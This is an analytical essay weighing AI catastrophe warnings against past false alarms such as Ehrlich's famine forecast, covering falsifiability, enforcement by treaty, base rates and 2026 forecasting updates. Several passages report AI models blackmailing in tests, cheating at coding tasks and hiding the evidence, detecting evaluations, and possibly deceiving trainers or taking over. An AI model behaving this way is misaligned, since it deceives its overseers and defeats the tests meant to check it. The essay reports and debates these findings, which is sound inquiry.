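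McKenzie borrows a question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world must survive before a forecaster admits that his reason for predicting its end was wrong. McKenzie wants to know the latest date by which Yudkowsky would concede, and predicts that he never will.

This is fair to ask of anyone who predicts disaster, but it applies better to Ehrlich than to Yudkowsky. Ehrlich said famine would come in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Yudkowsky says everyone will die if somebody builds a superhuman AI, so the years before anybody builds one do not count against his prediction. The nearest thing to a date in McKenzie's article is Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. They will start in 2027 or 2028, but their survival would hardly refute him, since he gave them a fair chance.

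### How an apocalypse fades

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor offers a theory of why these forecasters so seldom admit they were wrong. He traces popular fears that technology will destroy civilisation to the end of the First World War. (Victorian intellectuals had worried about running out of coal, but the public took no notice.) He thinks each fear since then has spread in much the same way.

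First, intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Then some of them vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, using looser assumptions, which the careful ones acknowledge. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the description without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the catastrophe and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

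Landau-Taylor objects to the step from "possible" to "soon". He cites a 2020 report on when transformative AI would arrive, in which Ajeya Cotra admitted to assuming a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse. He also cites *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, whose authors had to explain that 2027 was only their single most likely year and that their middle estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. He thinks the calculations rest on a group of experts' feeling that transformative AI will arrive soon.

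That describes the forecasts of 2020 better than the evidence of 2026. Landau-Taylor writes that this year's technology does not seem especially close to destroying civilisation. Yudkowsky, writing the same spring in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, pointed to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model able to find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. He argued that its misuse could have taken down the American power grid, a claim people would have dismissed as fantasy in 2024. Its abilities are little evidence of whether a future AI would turn on its makers, but they give people a reason beyond intuition to think that dangerous AI could come soon.

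Landau-Taylor's standard for a failed forecast also favours sceptics. Between the wars, British politicians feared that bombers would wipe out European civilisation. Bombers did attack European cities, and the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, but he counts the fear as mistaken because civilisation recovered. Raids like those on Dresden were still a good reason to worry about bombing in 1932.

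But he doesn't treat the pattern as a refutation. He grants that technology grows more destructive over time and says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He complains that people accept predictions with steps missing, which is a reason to read the argument about AI closely.

In *The Doom Franchise*, a post from 17 November 2026, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) also compares AI forecasting to Ehrlich's, but only up to a point. He describes how *The Limits to Growth* (1972) backed Ehrlich's rough sums with a computer simulation, and he thinks AI forecasters have borrowed the same false air of objectivity. But he calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, and companies are spending trillions of dollars to make them come true.

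In 1968, nobody was raising money to cause a famine, and farmers, plant breeders and parents all had reasons to prevent one, so it was reasonable to hope for McGuire's unimagined fix. With AI, the fix has to arrive while some of the world's richest companies compete to build the technology people fear. Recht goes too far when he writes that these companies want a machine that will kill everyone or keep people as pets. They want powerful AI, and people disagree about what would follow.

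### Can anyone test the warnings?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) turn McKenzie's question about dates into an objection to method. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all valuable work. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by present methods will develop alien goals and, once powerful enough, kill everyone in pursuing them.

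Barnett and his colleagues ask what the theory predicts about the weaker systems that people can study now, rather than asking to see a hostile superintelligence. If it predicts nothing about them, they argue, no observation could count against it until it was too late. When a chatbot behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that its makers trained it to seem friendly. The critics compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office.

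The book's online appendix lists evidence, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated at coding tasks and drove users into delusion. Barnett and his colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are very human vices, so this evidence favours human-like motives over alien ones. They also write that the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AIs plotting murder, which rarely happens. This conflicts with their complaint that the theory can't be tested, because if good behaviour today counts against the theory, then it is testable and doing badly.

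Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that it makes that prediction, because a weak AI has nothing to gain from a rebellion it would lose. On their view, a safe AI and a dangerous one would both behave well for now. This view is coherent, but it means that they cannot take reassurance from a friendly chatbot and need other evidence to persuade anyone else.

One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replied that many arguments about AI have to be logical instead of empirical, since the behaviour in question may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader argued that if a person can work out a strategy for deceiving the trainers, a more capable model might too, and added that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, sceptics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Others traded accusations about money. Mechanize profits if AI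 advances, and Yudkowsky's institute depends on donors who fear it, but neither fact makes a theory more or less testable.

Defenders of the warnings also argue that a prediction can only be tested against a rival one. They predicted, contrary to most opinion, that general AI would arrive within decades and act as an agent. But they now have to convince people who expected the same but without a catastrophe, and they can't point to a similar success against that group.

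The logical reply is right that an argument can be good before there is data. But that doesn't show that this one is good, and Landau-Taylor warns about long chains of plausible steps like it. It is more useful to test a claim the critics make themselves. They say that OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because engineers released them, found faults and patched them, and they expect this to continue. If stronger models turn out to hide their faults better, that expectation will be harder to defend. Yudkowsky says this has begun. According to him, the latest models can usually detect when someone is testing them, and may cheat on a coding test and then remove the evidence.

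Critics who call AI warnings untestable also cannot say that those warnings have failed as Ehrlich's forecast for the 1970s did, because that forecast was testable. If AI warnings are untestable, they are more like his later ones, which still predicted disaster but no longer gave dates.

### Sterilisation and airstrikes

McKenzie's second lesson is about what people do when they believe forecasts of catastrophe. In March 2023 Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was too weak. In *Time* magazine he called for an international ban and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". To McKenzie, this proposal had "grim echoes" of forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, which he blames on Ehrlich's ideas.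 Ehrlich's endorsement of coercion is enough to support the comparison, even though India's programme was much older than his book.

Yudkowsky has since explained that he wants a treaty to gather specialised AI chips into a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. Like tax law, it would be backed by force that everyone could foresee and avoid. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, the great powers would first tell it to shut the centre down, and would bomb the centre with conventional weapons only if diplomacy failed. He says he spelt this out because wars start when governments misread each other's threats. In the comments on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a reader quoted his apology for an earlier off-the-cuff remark about a treaty that would involve nuclear weapons.

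He rejects private violence, including a petrol bomb that someone threw at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. One reason is that it would not work, because other researchers and companies would carry on.

His proposal differs from India's campaign in one large respect. Indian officials set out to sterilise people and had succeeded when they had sterilised millions, whereas an airstrike would mean that his policy had failed. A government could also avoid an airstrike by not building the data centre, while the men whom Indian police took from railway stations could not avoid sterilisation.

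But predictable force can still be unjust, as Yudkowsky himself says. Much of India's sterilisation campaign was predictable. Drivers knew they needed a certificate to renew their licences, and clerks knew what would happen to their pay.

The parallel is closest on consent. Coria defended Ehrlich for working through government, and Yudkowsky can say the same, but in both cases the force would fall on people with no say in the decision. Ehrlich wanted the US government to put pressure on India, and Yudkowsky wants the signatories of a treaty to enforce it on countries that never signed. One commenter on his original article, reposted as *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, knew of no treaty that allows this except in defence against an attack, and noted that Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor was unlawful. Yudkowsky is encouraged by the international effort that slowed the spread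 of nuclear weapons, but the commenter pointed out that governments did this without agreeing to bomb every suspected reactor.

Yudkowsky has a better reason than Ehrlich had for thinking that partial measures would not be enough. Every birth that parents chose to avoid would have eased a food shortage a little, so voluntary family planning could have helped. Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5 per cent of AI research would save nobody, because the rest would reach the same end slightly later. Some compulsion is hard to avoid if he is right about the danger. But he accepts a risk of war, even with a nuclear-armed country, and the world would have run that risk for nothing if he is wrong.

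A reader of Alexander's essay proposed the rule that anyone who thinks saving the world requires serious human rights violations is probably mistaken. Another replied that eugenics was common sense to many people in the 1930s, so common sense is a poor safeguard. The rule would still have ruled out Sanjay Gandhi's forced sterilizations. It is less clear whether it would rule out an AI treaty backed by force, since states already threaten force to control who gets weapons.

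Yudkowsky mocks people who reason that if a belief could be used to justify violence, it must be false. He is right that this is a fallacy, and McKenzie relies on it to get from his second lesson to his first. But people should want more evidence before adopting a violent remedy. McKenzie also condemns the six-month pause, because it would delay new drugs that might save lives, but laboratories could have resumed work afterwards, whereas an airstrike on North Korea or a sterilisation can't be undone.

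## Whether past scares are a fair base rate for AI

In 2024, a year after "Galton, Ehrlich, Buck", Alexander wrote an essay about people who think AI will be safe because some earlier fear came to nothing. They often cite overpopulation, he says, but the example this time was coffee. Daniel Jeffries, who writes about AI, had posted a history of the kings who closed coffee houses and the Muslim rulers who condemned coffee as an intoxicant, and predicted that children who grow up with AI would find today's fears just as strange. Mowshowitz (2024) collected the replies in *AI #45*. The journalist Matthew Yglesias objected that anyone could have used the same history against people who worried about crack in the 1980s or about the mass marketing of oxycodone.

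### The coffee argument

Alexander calls this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and looks for a version of it that works. It can't rest on a rule that new technologies turn out well, because overpopulation is not a technology. It also can't rest on the fact that the world has never ended, because Ehrlich predicted mass death rather than human extinction, and disasters on that scale have happened, including the Black Death and the Second World War.

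The coffee story may be meant to show that warnings can fail, since one did. But that refutes only people who are certain that AI will end in disaster, and few are. Or Jeffries may have wanted to remind readers of all the other panics that came to nothing, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander answers that people worried too little about other dangers, such as tobacco, which killed millions, and lead in petrol, which poisoned children. The reminder would help only if somebody had shown that panics outnumber missed dangers, a task he puts somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

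In his last reading, the coffee scare is one small piece of evidence among many. Good tanks don't guarantee that an army will win a war, but they are some evidence that it will, provided that whoever mentions them wasn't looking only for that army's strengths. The coffee scare would likewise be weak evidence about AI if someone had picked it at random from everything people have feared, but Jeffries chose it knowing that the fear had proved unfounded.

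Alexander then admits that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to start one. Alexander had liked this story as a warning against being sure that nobody can build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. But it is a single case, and a hostile reader could reduce it to "one thing turned out to be possible, so this will too".

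The best objection to his essay came from a reader who imagined a layperson hearing one expert argue at length that AI will kill everyone and another argue just as convincingly that it won't. If the layperson can't find the mistake in either case, the reader argued, it is reasonable to fall back on how often people have wrongly predicted the end of the world. I see little wrong with this as a starting point, though a second reader who defended it added that it doesn't justify ignoring the evidence about AI. A third thought that dangers experts missed also help the sceptic, because they show how little experts foresee. That may be so, but a person who distrusts all forecasts must also distrust the forecast that AI will be safe.

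The blogger Algon went further in 2025 and argued that many of the warnings people laugh at were right. Machines did put textile workers out of work, books did make people worse at memorising poems, and coffee houses did breed revolution. One reply in *AI #45* points out that Charles II tried to ban coffee houses in 1675, and that thirteen years later English lords invited a Dutch army to invade.

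Algon concedes that the prophets got many details wrong and that the benefits were usually worth the harm. He also overreaches, claiming without figures that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. Still, his examples make false alarms harder to count, because a warning can be right about a change but wrong about how bad it will be, and a weaver in 1810 would have judged the same warning differently than a modern shopper would. This does little to vindicate Ehrlich, who was right that the population would keep growing but wrong about the famine he predicted.

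### What a base rate can do

A base rate can be low without making warnings worthless. The following numbers are invented. Suppose people fear 1,000 different harms and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are real. Serious warnings precede 80 per cent of the real ones and 20 per cent of the rest. That makes 40 warnings about real harms and 190 about imaginary ones, so 83 per cent of all warnings are false alarms. But the chance that a feared harm is real, given a warning, is

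(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 17%

The warning has raised the probability from 5 per cent to 17. A sceptic could correctly say that it is still low, and a worrier that it has more than tripled.

How much a warning should raise the probability of a danger depends mostly on how well the people who give warnings can tell real dangers from imaginary ones. Suppose 5 per cent of possible dangers are real and people warn about 80 per cent of those. If they also warned about 80 per cent of the harmless cases, a warning would carry no information and the probability that the danger was real would stay at 5 per cent. If they warned about only 5 per cent of the harmless cases, a warning would raise that probability to 46 per cent.

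Nobody knows the true figures, and two cases are too few to establish them. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. If eugenics and overpopulation are the only cases, and neither warning came true, the rule gives the next warning a (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25 per cent, chance of coming true. If there were ten warnings and none came true, the chance would be 1/12, or about 8 per cent. If two more warnings were added to those ten and both had come true, it would be 3/14, or about 21 per cent.

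The rule assumes that the cases are alike and that every success rate was equally plausible at the outset, which is generous to warnings. Whoever draws up the list can more than halve the estimate, or nearly restore it, by choosing which cases to include. Any reasonable method would have the same problem with so few cases.

### Which cases to count

People usually cite eugenics and overpopulation because they know how both turned out. Every warning in a list of famous false alarms failed, so the list can't show how reliable warnings are in general. A fair list would have to collect warnings as people made them, before anyone knew the outcome. McGuire saw this problem when he asked his readers for worries that had proved justified.

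Some harms also failed to appear because people acted. Another of Alexander's readers complained that climate sceptics cite the ozone layer and the Year 2000 computer bug as false alarms, although governments phased out the chemicals and programmers fixed the code. One way to check whether precautions prevented a harm is to look at people who took none. A reader had expected the bug to hurt the many small businesses that did nothing, and was still puzzled that it hadn't, so that warning was probably exaggerated, even though others heeded it. Ehrlich can't argue that action prevented the famine he predicted, because he said it would come whatever anyone did.

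Repeated warnings are also easy to miscount. Alexander has told a story about someone who takes an untested drug while a friend warns that 100 milligrams may be unsafe, then 250, then 500. Each dose proves safe, so the person stops listening, takes 1,000 and dies. How much the three safe doses should damage the friend's credibility depends on how likely the friend said harm was. If each dose had a 10 per cent chance of doing harm, all three would be safe 73 per cent of the time. If the chance were 90 per cent, three safe doses would be a one-in-a-thousand event. Ehrlich was certain, so his failed forecast should count heavily against him.

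Extinction is even harder to count, because nobody would be left to record a warning that came true. Anyone who checks past warnings of human extinction will therefore find that none came true, even if the danger was often great. Survivors can learn from this record how often people raise the alarm over harmless things, which is the 20 per cent in the invented example, but not how often such dangers are real. One reader suggested counting near misses instead, as people do for disasters at sea, but thought that no incidents resembled an AI catastrophe closely enough to show how many near misses to expect for each disaster. This problem doesn't excuse the famine forecasts, because a famine that killed hundreds of millions would have left billions of people to record it.

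### How closely the cases match

Yudkowsky replied to Jeffries that a builder who wants people to trust a bridge should show them the design and the calculations. Nobody has such calculations for AI. This is one reason people turn to history, so it matters how closely AI resembles the cases they choose.

Experts disagree about AI, as they did about eugenics and overpopulation. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can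 control and switch off, and others saw it as an agent that will develop drives of its own.

The least worried respondents also knew least about the theory of AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that advocates should explain their concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so their worry may explain their knowledge.

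In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about extinction disagree about what will happen and what causes what, but seldom about present facts. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, agree on what AI can do now. LeCun uses past technologies as a base rate. He argues that every technological breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures, so he expects people to correct mistakes gradually. Yampolskiy answers that there is no second chance after an extinction, which amounts to denying that the base rate applies.

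Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but at least they disagree in public, unlike most of the demographers who doubted Ehrlich. Warnings about past technologies also tended to come from outsiders, as one of Alexander's readers noted, whereas many of the people who warn about AI helped to build it. This makes coffee a poor comparison, but it doesn't weaken the comparison with eugenics, which had geneticists among its keenest supporters.

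The largest difference is the role of innovation. Ehrlich went wrong partly because he left out what plant breeders could do, and many people have learned from his mistake to bet on human ingenuity. With AI, ingenuity creates the danger. Someone who applied that lesson in 2020 should have expected AI to improve faster than cautious people thought. Inventors may also find defences, and LeCun imagines personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. But the past success of farming is no reason to think such defences will arrive in time.

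Sceptics used to say that worrying about superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a reply that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe. The sceptics' objection has become less convincing with time, but 42 per cent of respondents in Field's survey still agreed that AI that could outperform humans was too far away to be worth worrying about.

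### The evidence of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes dated predictions and grades them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. But by April, Kokotajlo had moved his middle estimate for the automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

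In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15 before, which is 1.9 times as fast. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research now accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed.

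In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that was under 4 per cent even in their most aggressive forecast. They now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

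This record is a better guide to these forecasters than Ehrlich's is. They have erred in both directions and changed their minds within months, while he defended the same book for half a century. But so far they have mostly shown skill at predicting what AI will be able to do. Ehrlich was also right that the population would keep growing, which was easy to measure, but wrong that this growth would lead to mass starvation. Nobody has been able to test the corresponding step for AI, from great ability to catastrophe.

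Suppose, again with invented numbers, that powerful AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is 2 per cent. If new evidence raises the chance of arrival to 60 per cent, the risk triples to 6 per cent, but that evidence does not show whether the 10 per cent was right. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, but their record of graded predictions covers the pace of progress, not safety.

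Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, gave a more specific warning the same month. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. People will be able to check this in November 2027. However, he described a takeover as possible, so if none has happened by then, that would count against him only to the extent that he had thought it likely.

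Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a position between alarm and dismissal in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations can change than on what the technology can do. They want many kinds of defence against its risks, not only alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand shocks.

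Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and objected to treating it as a separate species. One of Alexander's readers preferred the species comparison, and another asked what had become of the Neanderthals. Electricity suggests a disruptive but manageable change and the Neanderthals suggest extinction, so anyone who chooses one comparison over the other has already taken a side on most of what is in dispute.

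Kapoor and his colleagues are convincing about hospitals, schools and offices, which take years to reorganise. They are less convincing about an AI company that automates its own research, because it can do that without waiting for others to adapt. Resilience would be useful even if they are wrong about the pace of change.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

People rarely need to know whether a warning is true before they act on it. A precaution is worth taking if

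p × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss that the precaution would avert and C is everything it costs, including any harm it does. Take the sceptic's list of ten false alarms, which gave 8 per cent. At that probability, a precaution that would avert the whole loss is worth up to 8 per cent of it, and one that would avert half is worth up to 4 per cent. When the possible loss is very large, a low base rate still leaves room for a good deal of spending on safety research, outside inspection and emergency planning. It might justify a pause as well, depending on what the delay would cost and whether it would make AI any safer.

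Some of Alexander's readers feared that this reasoning would justify anything, because if extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero supports any measure to prevent it. They compared this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money by promising or threatening something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Another reader replied that a risk above 1 per cent is not tiny. That is true, but measures to reduce the risk can also be dangerous. A treaty that lowered the risk from AI by one percentage point but raised the risk of an equally bad nuclear war by two would make the world less safe, however highly anyone valued survival.

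L should also count only the loss that a measure averts beyond what a gentler one would. Forced sterilisation in India did badly by this standard even if the famine forecast was reasonable, because voluntary family planning could have prevented many of the same births. Most of the people who would have needed food in the 1970s were also already alive by 1976, so the operations could have eased hunger only years later. If famine had been half as likely, the expected benefit would have halved, but the harm to the men who were sterilised would have been the same.
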